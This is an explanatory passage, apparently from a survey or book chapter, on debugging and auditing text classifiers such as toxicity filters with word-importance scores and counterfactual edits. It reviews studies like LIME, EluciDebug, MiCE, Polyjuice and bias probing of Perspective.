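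Every worker saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done with the posts alone. They probably would not have done very well. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on 20 Newsgroups and still missed the serious problems in the data. Researchers had missed them too, and published classifiers for this task that would not work on other texts.

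In the next experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each worker saw ten posts with ten important words in each, and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers deleted each worker's marked words from the training data and retrained the classifier. The first round had ten workers and so produced ten new classifiers. Five new workers then examined each of these, producing 50 more, and a third round produced 250. The workers didn't know that the web pages existed, yet average accuracy on these pages rose with every round.

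A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds that led to each final classifier took just under 11 minutes. Workers deleted about 200 words over the three rounds when SP-LIME picked the posts, compared with 157 when the posts were random. The classifiers also improved more with SP-LIME's picks. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. At least half of them chose 174 of the roughly 200 words, and all of them chose 68.

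These are the most persuasive results in favour of word scores, partly because the researchers hadn't planted the bug and it had fooled experts. But the bug was also easy to fix. "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, so deleting it loses no useful information, whereas a toxicity filter sometimes needs the word "gay" to recognise abuse.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a well-known study in which a classifier had to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. They deliberately gave it a flaw by training it on 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. As a result, it called almost any animal on snow a wolf. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They looked at ten predictions, two of them wrong, and answered questions about the classifier. They then saw the same pictures again with explanations that showed only the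 parts of each picture that had mattered most.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. No group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so the second look could account for part of the change. The flaw also determined nearly every prediction, which makes it much easier to spot than a bias that affects one comment in two hundred.

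### Turning explanations into repairs

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe the deletion experiment as one example of a general loop, which they found in 15 studies. People see explanations of what the model does and give feedback, which a program or a developer uses to update the model. The loop can run once, but repeating it lets people deal with the worst bugs first, since the explanations change after each update and smaller bugs become visible.

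In most of the studies on text classification, people gave feedback by marking words as relevant or irrelevant. In others they adjusted the words' scores, corrected labels, rated how relevant a training example was, or judged rules that the model appeared to follow. In the most demanding form that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni mention, people write down their reasoning, for example that "dumb" directly before a hateful word should make both words count for more. This conveys more information than a list of bad words but takes more skill. Non-experts tend to comment on the few words that surprise them most, and they are better at saying that a word shouldn't matter than at saying how much it should.

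There are three ways to update the model. The quickest is to change its internal numbers directly, as users of the 2009 email program did when they dragged the bars in its charts. This works only if people can understand what the numbers mean, which rules out BERT. Another way is to retrain the model after deleting misleading words from the training data, correcting labels or adding examples that break a false association, such as harmless comments with the word "gay". This works for any model that can be retrained.

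Developers can also leave the data alone and change the training process. Wang and colleagues did this for hate speech classifiers by adding a penalty for relying on identity terms:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

Training normally minimises $L_{\text{task}}$, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. The added term, $L_{\text{debias}}$, is the average word-importance score of the identity terms in a text, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The model is therefore trained to predict the right labels while relying less on words like "black" or "Muslim". Wang and colleagues found that such penalties usually reduced several kinds of bias with little or no loss of accuracy.

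The results for one of the methods, integrated gradients, show that the benefits can be uneven. In a BERT classifier for comments that mention Black or white people, the penalty cut the gap between the groups' false-negative rates from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gap in false-positive rates, which is the one that matters to people whose harmless comments are removed, grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in versions that the researchers had selected to keep it small.

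### What a good debugging tool needs

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) described what an explanation needs if people are to use it to correct a model. It should be sound, meaning it doesn't present the model as simpler than it is. It should also be complete, meaning it leaves out nothing important, but it shouldn't overwhelm the reader. These aims conflict. If a model uses 10,000 words, an explanation that shows ten of them is easy to read but far from complete.

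The other principles concern the corrections. Users should be able to act on the explanation and undo anything they do. The system should always honour their feedback, because people stop giving it if it seems to have no effect. It should also show them every small change that results.

Kulesza and colleagues built these principles into EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email inbox and sorts messages into two folders. Like the 2009 program, it uses a form of naive Bayes, but it starts with only ten words instead of about 16,000. Users can add words, remove them, or drag a bar up to make a word count for more, which has the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word to the training messages. When the user labels more messages, the program increases the imaginary occurrences in proportion, so that the new data doesn't gradually outweigh the correction. Arrows show which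 predictions have become more or less certain, and a grey background marks messages that have just changed folders.

The researchers asked 77 people with little or no programming experience to improve a classifier that separated messages about hockey from messages about baseball. It had learned from only ten messages, and 1,185 more were available without labels. Forty participants used EluciDebug. The other 37 had a version without explanations or word controls, so they could only label messages. Everyone had 30 minutes.

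The EluciDebug group built better classifiers, with an average F1 score of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for the other group. (F1 combines precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, with recall, and its maximum is 1.) They also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. Each of their changes improved the classifier about twice as much as a change in the other group. They labelled an average of 47 messages, compared with 182 in the other group.

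These figures are for classifiers that used a small number of selected words. When the researchers recalculated the results with every word in the labelled messages, as many text classifiers do, the order reversed. The group that had only labelled messages reached 0.94, and the EluciDebug group 0.87. The labelling group had supplied almost four times as many labels, and labels are more useful to a model that can learn from every word. But when the groups were compared after the same number of actions, the labelling group was never ahead. Word corrections are therefore most valuable when labels are scarce or expensive. A toxicity filter may need five people from the affected community to judge a single reclaimed slur, which makes its labels much more expensive than labels for messages about hockey and baseball.

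The comparison can't separate the effect of seeing explanations from the effect of being able to correct words, since one group had both and the other had neither. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separated the two effects, using the same two sports and a weak classifier that was 76.5% accurate. Some participants labelled 20 emails, and others named the three most useful words in each. When the researchers later applied this feedback, the labels raised accuracy to 83.6% on average and the words raised it to 86.2%. Whether participants had seen the classifier's own important words changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

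This result supports asking people about words more than it supports showing them scores. It may not apply to less obvious bugs, such as a classifier associating "Posting" with atheism. People can list words about hockey without help, but they wouldn't guess that association until an explanation showed it to them.

### Trust and frustration

Debugging also affects the people who do it, especially if they are ordinary users rather than developers. Smith-Renner and colleagues measured this in two experiments with 180 people each. Participants imagined having to sort their boss's email and reviewed a classifier's predictions. Half of them saw the three most influential words in each email. Some could give feedback on labels or words, and others couldn't give any.

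With the weak classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less willing to trust or use it. Letting people give feedback had the opposite effects, so they were least happy when they saw explanations but couldn't respond to them. In the second experiment, the classifier was right 94.4% of the time, and neither explanations nor feedback clearly affected frustration. But people trusted this better classifier less if they had to suggest words without seeing which ones it already used.

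If a classifier gets a quarter of emails wrong and relies on odd words, people should trust it less, and one purpose of an explanation is to help them do so. It is more worrying that, among participants who had given the weak classifier no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong. Several believed that such systems learn from their mistakes on their own.

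Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, found a similar illusion. In an earlier study, they had asked people to correct the boxes that a program drew around faces in photographs, and doing so made people trust the program less. The new experiments tested whether correcting words would have the same effect. Participants reviewed a classifier that decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks, and one group corrected the classifier's list of the five most important words. The researchers had deliberately made three words, including "hardware", count towards history instead of computer science.

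Correcting the words didn't lower trust among either the 144 online workers or the 94 computer science students. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because there is no single right list of important words, so people felt they were teaching the classifier their own way of thinking and not just fixing its errors. They didn't test this explanation directly. Participants in all groups also came to believe that the classifier was improving from round to round, although the researchers only pretended to update it and its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

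A platform that invites users to correct its filter therefore can't take their satisfaction as evidence that the filter works better. It has to measure the errors before and after the corrections. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also advise getting feedback from developers and subject experts where possible, and combining the views of several people before changing a model. Some bugs are found only through users' feedback, though, and a moderation filter's misreading of reclaimed slurs is probably one of them.

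### Is the work too slow?

The most common practical objection to local explanations is that they take too much labour. A website may receive thousands of comments an hour, and nobody can read the word scores for all of them. If a bug affects one comment in 200, an inspector who picks comments at random must read 200 explanations, on average, to see it once. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni regard this as a limitation, and it is a major reason some researchers prefer to examine the model as a whole.

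Supporters of word scores reply that people don't need to choose texts at random. SP-LIME was an early method for selecting them, and the workers who improved the newsgroup classifier read only ten posts per round. Other researchers explain only the wrong predictions, or choose the most informative texts. A program can also screen the scores first. In a toxicity filter, it could sort all comments by the score of any identity term and show inspectors only the top of the list.

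Wang and colleagues tested whether such sorting would find biased decisions. They compared 16 variants of word scoring on comments about race, gender and religion. They checked whether the identity term's score in each comment correlated with individual unfairness, which is how much the prediction changes when another group's name replaces the original. For BERT and comments about race, the best variants, which delete one word at a time, had correlations of 0.62 to 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Qwen3-4B, a small language model that the researchers prompted to detect hate speech, the best correlation was only 0.32. KernelSHAP, a popular method, had correlations of only 0.21 and 0.02 on the two models, so an inspector who picks a method because it is popular may choose a poor one.

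Even a modest correlation can save a lot of reading. The researchers took 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments about race and flagged the half with the highest gradient scores for identity terms. Swapping the group's name changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other half. An inspector could have skipped those other 2,000 comments and missed very little bias of this kind.

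Asking a language model to find the biased predictions worked much less well. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions as biased, and these were less biased on average than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, did better but still much worse than the gradient scores. Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might do better. The study also left out models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their predictions depended mostly on that reasoning, and scores for the words in the comment revealed little. Many of today's best models work this way, which limits the use of word scores for prompted classifiers.

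Someone who already has a list of identity terms can swap them and measure unfairness directly, which is the better method for comparing whole models. Wang and colleagues found that word scores didn't reliably pick out the fairest of several models, while direct measurement on a few hundred comments was more accurate and usually took fewer resources. Word scores have an advantage when the list is incomplete. In one test, the researchers measured bias with 222 words for each gender but looked only at the scores of a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her". These scores detected biased predictions almost as well as scores for the full list.

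Language models can also suggest what to look for. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads small batches of training texts and proposes patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task. For each pattern, it writes a short true-or-false test that a computer can run on any text. Another model later edits texts to check whether the pattern affects the classifier. An inspector could run the tests on a large collection and read word scores only for the texts that match.

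Computing the scores can be harder than reading them, depending on the inspector's access. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from 5,000 altered copies of a text. An outside auditor limited to one query per second would need 83 minutes for the same explanation. Short comments need fewer queries, since deleting words from a six-word sentence gives only 64 possible versions, counting the original and the empty one. Developers don't face this limit and can use gradients.

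After the sorting, people still have to judge what they see, and there is less evidence about how well they do this. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of scoring methods, most evaluations involve no people, and tests with experts on systems in real use are rare. Wang and colleagues ran a small study in which six people looked at explanations for 48 predictions about race and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on bias. With the best method, which deletes one word at a time and ignores the direction of the change, their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the measured unfairness. With the worst, a gradient method that keeps the direction, the correlation was slightly below zero. Four of the six found bias easier to detect when the display showed only how much a word mattered, and not which way it pushed the decision. All six knew they were looking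 for racial bias, which gave them a considerable advantage over an inspector who doesn't yet know what is wrong.

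## The case for showing small edits that change the decision

Word scores show that "gay" contributed most to the filter's decision to hide "My gay neighbour plays loud music". They don't show whether the filter would have published the same complaint about a different neighbour, or what the author could have written instead. A counterfactual explanation answers such questions by putting the original text beside a slightly edited version that gets a different decision.

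Suppose the website has lowered its threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, and an inspector submits four edited versions of the comment. The scores are invented.

| Edit | Words changed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 | Hidden |
| "gay" to "straight" | 1 | 0.25 | Published |
| "gay" to "bisexual" | 1 | 0.61 | Hidden |
| "loud" to "quiet" | 1 | 0.65 | Hidden |
| "plays loud music" to "bakes bread" | 3 | 0.45 | Published |

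Changing "gay" to "straight" makes the fault plain because the decision changes while the complaint and the grammar stay the same. A reader can see this without knowing what a word score of 0.47 means. The result is also exact, because the 0.25 comes from the filter itself and not from an approximation like LIME's. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) argue in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model for this reason. But this guarantee covers only the texts shown. Which edits change the decision also depends on the threshold, since at 0.7 all four would have got the comment published.

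### Why this and not that

The main argument for counterfactuals comes from research on how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, concludes that people want contrastive explanations, which tell them why one thing happened rather than another. People often leave the alternative unstated.

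A contrastive question is also easier to answer, because one needs to know only how the two cases differ, not every cause of the event. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that draws on Miller's review, cites the philosopher Peter Lipton on this point.

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives the example of a question about where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use. The answer is "drawer" rather than "bed" because nobody is using the pillow case, and "drawer" rather than "laundry hamper" because it is clean. Word scores for "drawer" might highlight both "clean" and "not in use" without showing which one rules out the hamper. Some software displays word scores for every label side by side, but Miller's review suggests that this isn't enough, because the reader still has to find the difference between two complete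 explanations.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports an objection from the philosopher Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks older theories could account for them even if they were. The paper still considers contrastive explanations worth pursuing, partly because explaining one case is simpler than explaining the whole model.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, from counterfactual explanations, which show what small change to the input would lead to a different outcome. The distinction mostly disappears when the only labels are "hide" and "publish", but when there are many possible labels, an edit may produce one that nobody asked about.

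Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals to help people affected by automated decisions understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. The swap from "gay" to "straight" helps with the first two, and is good evidence for a complaint to the website. It is useless as advice on getting a different decision, because the neighbour is gay.

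### The closest text with a different label

Formally, a counterfactual for a text $x$ is the closest text $x'$ that gets a different label:

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\, d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad y(x')=y_c,\qquad y_c\neq y(x)$$

Here $y(x)$ is the classifier's label for the text, $y_c$ is the label that the inspector wants to compare it with, and $d$ measures the size of the edit. For text, $d$ is usually the smallest number of words that one must insert, delete or replace. Wachter and colleagues used a softer version, which Mothilal and colleagues restate as

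$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\; \text{yloss}\bigl(f(x'),y_c\bigr)+|x-x'|$$

The first term penalizes a score $f(x')$ far from the desired outcome, and the second penalizes distance from the original. This version suits data in tables, where a program can raise an applicant's income a little at a time and check how the score changes. A word can't be changed by a small amount. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the program can replace one word of a six-word comment in about 180,000 ways and two words in about 13.5 billion ways, and most of the results are nonsense.

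The closest text that changes the decision can also be a bad explanation. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that counterfactual explanations of neural networks produce adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a model through changes that shouldn't matter. A filter might publish the neighbour comment if someone misspelled "gay", but we would learn little from this about how it treats ordinary writing. Programs that write counterfactuals for text therefore try to keep the edited version fluent as well as close to the original.

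### One flip does not settle the cause

An inspector who saw only the edit about baking bread might conclude that the filter hides complaints about noise, and one who saw only the swap from "gay" to "bisexual" might conclude that sexual orientation made no difference. Both inspectors would be misled, even though both edits are real outputs of the filter.

The formal definition helps a little because it ranks the one-word edit above the three-word edit, but it ranks edits of the same size equally. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a headline about many technologies being a waste of time and money, which a classifier labelled as science and technology. Changing "technologies" to "jobs" switched the label to business news. Changing "time" to "investment" did too, although the headline was still about technology.

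One solution is to show several edits that differ from each other. Mothilal and colleagues add a reward for diversity to Wachter's formula. For two counterfactuals at a distance $d$ from each other, the reward is

$$1-\frac{1}{(1+d)^2}$$

Their program, DiCE, works on tables, but the idea can also be applied to text if $d$ counts changed words. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in one edit and with "heterosexual" in the other gives two texts that differ by one word, so the reward is 0.75. Pairing the "straight" edit with the edit about baking bread gives a distance of four words and a reward of 0.96. An inspector learns more from the second pair because it shows that the filter's decision depends on both the neighbour's orientation and the complaint.

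The inspector can then combine the edits. If "My straight neighbour bakes bread" scored 0.05, changing the orientation would shift the score by 0.46 in the complaint about noise and by 0.40 in the remark about bread. The inspector can use these four versions to separate the two causes in this comment, but not to draw conclusions about other comments.

Chemmengath and colleagues' program, CAT, instead favors edits that clearly change a text's topic, and it lists the topics added or removed. It identifies topics with 42 small classifiers for subjects such as medicine and politics. In one example, changing "file-swapping" to "salary-swapping" in a headline about the owner of Kazaa, a file-sharing service, made the classifier being explained label it sports news. CAT reported that the edit had added the topics baseball and hockey and removed cryptography, which suggests that the classifier now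 treated Kazaa as a sports team.

In two studies with 75 people in total, participants saw edits and had to work out how the classifier had labelled the original headline. They did better with CAT than with MiCE or another earlier program. They also did well with CAT's edits alone, but found the explanations easier to understand when they included the topics. The task was fairly easy because people can often guess a headline's label by reading it. None of these headlines tested whether participants could spot a bias.

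### How MiCE writes an edit

The quality of a counterfactual explanation depends on the program that writes it. MiCE, which Ross and colleagues developed at the Allen Institute for AI, was an early program that could write such explanations for many kinds of classifier. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second model, the editor, to rewrite texts. The editor is a version of T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text.

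In the first stage, MiCE trains the editor to associate words with labels. It uses gradients to find the tokens in a training text that most affect the classifier's output, and hides the top 20% to 55%. The editor receives the label and the remaining text, and learns to restore the hidden tokens. After training on many film reviews, it fills the gaps in a positive review with praise.

In the second stage, MiCE gives the editor a text with gaps and the label the inspector wants instead. For the neighbour comment, the gradients would probably point to "gay", so the editor would get "My … neighbour plays loud music" with the label "harmless". It would suggest words for the gap, and the filter would score each result.

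MiCE uses a binary search to choose how much of the text to hide, between 0% and 55%. Hiding too little may leave the label unchanged, while hiding too much leads to unnecessary edits, so MiCE tries a smaller percentage if the label changes and a larger one if it doesn't. It tries four percentages, and the editor generates 15 versions for each, making 60 in the first round. If none gets the new label, MiCE keeps the three that came closest and edits them again, a method called beam search. With three starting texts, each later round produces 180 versions, and MiCE stops after at most three rounds.

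Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three classifiers built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The flip rate is the share of texts for which MiCE found an edit that produced the new label. Edit size is the number of changed words divided by the length of the original. Fluency compares how well a language model predicts the words of the edited and original texts, and a value of 1 means it predicts both equally well.

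| Task | Flip rate | Average edit size | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17.3% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |

Both the training and the gradients help keep edits small. On film reviews, an editor without the training stage changed 36% of the words, and one that hid words at random, instead of using gradients to choose them, changed about 26%.

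A typical film review in the test had about 230 tokens, so even at 17%, an average edit made around 40 changes, which is a lot to read. Some of those changes may have had no effect. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE doesn't check whether part of an edit would have been enough to change the decision, but an inspector can check by undoing the changes one at a time. MiCE also took about 15 seconds per review and needs the classifier's gradients, which outside auditors rarely have.

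### Film ratings and a planted phrase

MiCE's edits exposed a shortcut in the film review classifier, which was 95.9% accurate. One review praised a film's acting and characters and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the classifier then labelled the review negative.

Ross and colleagues noticed several edits like this and checked whether they formed a pattern. They took the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. For each word or number, they compared its share of all removals with its share of the text. For example, if "8/10" made up 0.1% of the text but 5% of the removals, MiCE would be removing it 50 times as often as expected from its frequency. They did the same for insertions.

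When MiCE turned positive reviews into negative ones, four of the five items with the highest removal ratios were ratings ("10/10", "8/10", "7/10" and "9"), and the fifth was "enjoyable". Ross and colleagues concluded that the classifier may ignore the content of a review that contains a rating. This shortcut makes more sense than relying on "Posting" to recognise atheism, because a rating is a good clue to a reviewer's opinion, but it would still fail on a review that quoted somebody else's rating.

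Word scores could probably have revealed this too, because the ratings were already in the reviews. In a second experiment, the researchers planted a bug in a reading-comprehension model. In a tenth of its training texts, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" just before the sentence containing the correct answer. The model's test accuracy was 84% with or without the bug. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained the phrase, and MiCE had often added it to texts that didn't have it, where word scores couldn't have highlighted it.

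This is an advantage for an inspector who doesn't know what to look for. However, MiCE's editor learns from the same training data as the model, so it may have inserted the phrase partly because it had seen it so often, not only because the phrase changed the answer. To be sure, an inspector would have to add the phrase to other texts without changing anything else. Ross and colleagues warn that someone could also use MiCE to edit hate speech just enough to get it past a toxicity classifier.

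### Edits that people fail to predict

MiCE searches only for edits that change the label, but edits that leave it unchanged can be just as informative. It would be alarming if the filter still hid the neighbour comment after someone changed "plays loud music" to "waters my plants". *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced a program that generates many kinds of edits without targeting any particular classifier.

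Polyjuice is a version of the language model GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues trained on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user can choose one of eight kinds of change, such as adding a negation, changing a quantity or deleting a phrase, and can mark where it should happen. Wu and colleagues expect Polyjuice to be less likely to repeat the patterns in the classifier's training data because it doesn't learn from that data.

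They used it to look for gaps in SHAP's word scores for a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. In one pair, the first question was how to help a friend with serious depression, and the second was how to help a friend "who is in depression". The model was 98.2% confident that these were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" in the second question little weight, yet changing it to "woman" changed the model's decision to "not duplicates". Changing "in depression" to "suicidal" did not change the decision, although SHAP had rated those words as important.

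Such mismatches arise partly because SHAP and LIME usually hide words instead of replacing them, and the model may react differently to a missing "friend" than to "woman" in its place. A mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, though. Helping a friend and helping a woman are arguably different questions, so the new label may be reasonable. The edit still exposed a dependence that the word scores had missed.

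Wu and colleagues then tested whether experts would find such cases on their own. They recruited 13 graduate students who had experience with model explanations. In each round, the students saw a pair of questions, the model's decision and the SHAP scores. They could write up to ten edits and see the model's response to each, and they wrote six on average. They then predicted the model's decision on six new edits. Two were random edits from Polyjuice, two were Polyjuice edits that contradicted the SHAP scores, and two were surprising edits written by other graduate students.

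The students got 45% of the surprising Polyjuice edits wrong (±6 percentage points), when random guessing would get 50% wrong. Their own experiments had been too narrow, since 84% of their edits changed words with some of the highest SHAP scores and so taught them little about the other words. They also made mistakes about words they had already tested. One student found that changing "help" to "play with" altered the decision, and wrongly assumed that changing "help" to "find" would too.

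This is strong evidence that an expert can study word scores, experiment with a model and still misunderstand it, but weaker evidence that counterfactuals solve the problem. The researchers had picked edits that contradicted the scores, so a high error rate was likely. They also didn't test whether learning the right answers helped the students predict further decisions. However, finding these edits with Polyjuice took little work. The graduate students who wrote surprising edits by hand needed up to two hours to cover 20 examples.

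### From one edit to a pattern

A surprising result from one edit may be a fluke, but an inspector can check by applying the same edit to many texts. Wu and colleagues did this with a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Such models are known to treat negation as a sign of contradiction.

In one example, the first sentence described a woman holding a baby by a window, and the second said she was looking out of it. The model correctly answered that the second neither followed from the first nor contradicted it. It gave the same answer when Polyjuice changed "is looking" to "is not looking", but answered "contradiction" for "isn't looking".

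The researchers then had Polyjuice add negations to 895 other examples that the model had correctly labeled "neither", and grouped the edits by type. Adding "not" changed the label to "contradiction" in about 43% of cases. Replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" changed it in 92.8%. Some new labels were right, since a negation can create a real contradiction, but many were wrong. A word score for "no" in one sentence wouldn't have shown how general the problem was.

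In the same way, an inspector of the toxicity filter could replace "gay" with "straight" in 1,000 harmless comments and count how many the filter stops hiding. Developers can also use the pairs of original and edited comments as training examples.

### Edits aimed at bias

The simplest way to test for bias is to swap or delete any words in the text that appear on a list of identity terms. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues at Google asked whether a language model could write better edits, and tested the results on Perspective.

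They started with real comments that clearly referred to a particular group and that nearly all annotators had judged harmless. They then gave each comment to LaMDA, Google's dialogue model at the time, with an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". LaMDA wrote up to 16 versions. A program discarded those that differed too much from the original or still seemed to mention the group, and at least two people rated the best remaining version. A usable version had to be fluent, make no reference to the group, deserve the same toxicity label and keep a similar meaning.

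LaMDA could make changes that no word list would suggest. In a comment saying that some people are born transgender, it replaced "transgender" with "left-handed". In another, it replaced the initials and the full name of a Jewish gun-rights group with those of the National Rifle Association.

Fryer and colleagues compared four methods on 200 comments that mentioned Islam. The last column shows the average difference between Perspective's scores for the usable versions and for the originals.

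| Method | Usable versions | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Replacing listed words with Christian ones | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Polyjuice | 10.5% | Too few to analyse |
| LaMDA | 62.3% | −0.15 |

The word list produced more usable versions than LaMDA, but its edits changed the score only about half as much. Fryer and colleagues suggest that Perspective may score all references to religion as somewhat toxic. If so, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would hide much of the problem, and an auditor who made only such swaps could conclude that Perspective treated Muslims fairly well when it was raising the toxicity score for mentions of both groups.

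Comments about Judaism gave a similar result, with average drops of 0.11 for LaMDA and 0.04 for the word list. For comments about gay, lesbian and bisexual people, the drops were much larger and about the same for both methods, at 0.25 and 0.28. Some of these averages come from as few as ten comments. The methods also succeeded on different comments, so the averages aren't fully comparable.

LaMDA's freedom can also make a change in score hard to explain. It turned a list containing the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar into one containing Democrats, Republicans and the Supreme Court. If the score falls after such a rewrite, the cause could be the missing reference to Islam or some other difference between the lists. A one-word swap is narrower but easier to interpret. Three of the researchers served as the raters. All three were white citizens of Western countries, and they note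 that this could have influenced which replacements they considered neutral.

### Changing the numbers instead of the words

Some swaps can't produce a sensible text, as the sentence about fasting for Ramadan showed. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) avoids this by leaving the words unchanged and editing the list of numbers that BERT computes from them.

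Suppose an inspector wants to know how a classifier would treat a man's biography if it were about a woman. The method finds the direction in which the numbers for men's and women's biographies differ on average. It then splits the representation $x$ into a part along that direction, $x^{\parallel}$, and the rest, $x^{\perp}$. It keeps the rest and replaces only the part that carries the gender:

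$$x_{\text{new}}=x^{\perp}+\left(W_z\,x^{\perp}+b_z\right)$$

The term in brackets predicts what $x^{\parallel}$ would be in an otherwise similar biography of a woman. The method learns $W_z$ and $b_z$ by linear regression on real biographies of women. If the man's biography had a value of 3.0 along the gender direction, and similar biographies of women had −2.2 on average, the method would change 3.0 to −2.2. The classifier then labels the new numbers as if they came from a text.

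To check the method, Lemberger and Saillenfest used artificial sentences whose gender or race they could also change by editing the words. The classifier had to recognise a person's mood. When mood had no connection with gender or race in the training data, the method's edits and the word edits led to the same label about 83% of the time. When the researchers built in a connection, agreement fell to 72% for gender and 74% for race. The method was therefore less reliable for biased classifiers, which an inspector most wants to find. It also overestimated the average effect of gender on the biased classifier's predictions, giving 0.28 instead of 0.23.

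On real biographies, the edits pointed to plausible gender stereotypes in a classifier that predicts occupations. It mislabelled some male interior designers as architects and some male paralegals as attorneys, but labelled them correctly when the edit changed their gender to female. It also mislabelled some female surgeons as physicians until the edit changed their gender to male. The edits are made to lists of numbers that nobody can read, so an inspector has to trust that the method changed only the gender. Only people who can see the model's internal numbers can use the method.

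### "No matter what" examples

Counterfactuals show what matters to a decision, but an inspector may want evidence that something doesn't matter. Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *NOMATTERXAI*, generate "no matter what" examples for this purpose. The technical name is alterfactual explanations. Instead of the smallest edit that changes the label, the program looks for the largest edit that doesn't:

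$$\max_{x'}\, d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad y(x')=y(x),\qquad |f(x')-f(x)|\le 0.05$$

The new text must also stay close to the original context. Each new word must be of the same kind as the one it replaces, so "Republicans" can become "Democrats", but "Monday" can't become "cool".

The program first deletes each word in turn to measure how much the score changes. Then, starting with the words that matter least, it tries to replace each one with an opposite from ConceptNet, a database of relations between words, or from ChatGPT. It keeps the replacement if the new text meets all the conditions, then moves on to the next word. In the neighbour example, it would reject the change from "loud" to "quiet", because the score falls by 0.06. If changing "My" to "Your" lowered the score by only 0.01, it would keep that change. Across four datasets and three classifiers, the program found an example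 for roughly 70% to 95% of texts.

The useful measure of bias is how often the program succeeds when it may change only identity terms. A classifier that ignores gender should give nearly the same score after every swap, while a biased one rarely will. Nguyen and colleagues found that the success rate fell as a separate measure of gender bias rose.

They also tested whether ordinary people could use this information. They recruited 149 online workers and excluded 29 for answering too quickly or failing an attention check. The other 120 judged which of two classifiers was less biased. The pairs were drawn from three classifiers whose measured gender bias was 17.1%, 5.5% and 0.7%. Participants chose correctly more often than chance for all three pairs.

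However, the workers didn't see any edited comments. For each classifier, they read a sentence that gave the percentage of cases in which its decisions stayed the same no matter how the researchers changed the genders. The study therefore shows that many people can understand such a percentage, but not that they can find bias by reading examples. The statistical evidence was also weakest for the pair of classifiers with the largest difference in bias, which is odd if the workers were responding to the size of the difference. The percentage could still be useful to a website's managers, who wouldn't have time to read hundreds of edited comments.

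### From chains of edits to causal graphs

Recent methods rely more on language models. UNMASK, the 2026 tool that proposes suspicious patterns in training data, tests those patterns by having a language model edit texts. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) combines thousands of edits into a diagram of how a prompted language model reaches its decisions.

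The diagram is a causal graph, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first directly affects the second. For a toxicity filter, the items might include "contains an insult", "mentions sexual orientation" and the final label. An arrow from "mentions sexual orientation" to the label would suggest a bug, and an arrow from "mentions sexual orientation" to "contains an insult" would suggest a different one, in which the model detects an insult because the comment mentions a gay person.

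The language model first labels a set of texts. It then looks at small batches of them and proposes concepts that distinguish the labels. It also records which labels each concept supports in each text. In a medical task, for example, it might treat a headache as evidence for both migraine and sinusitis.

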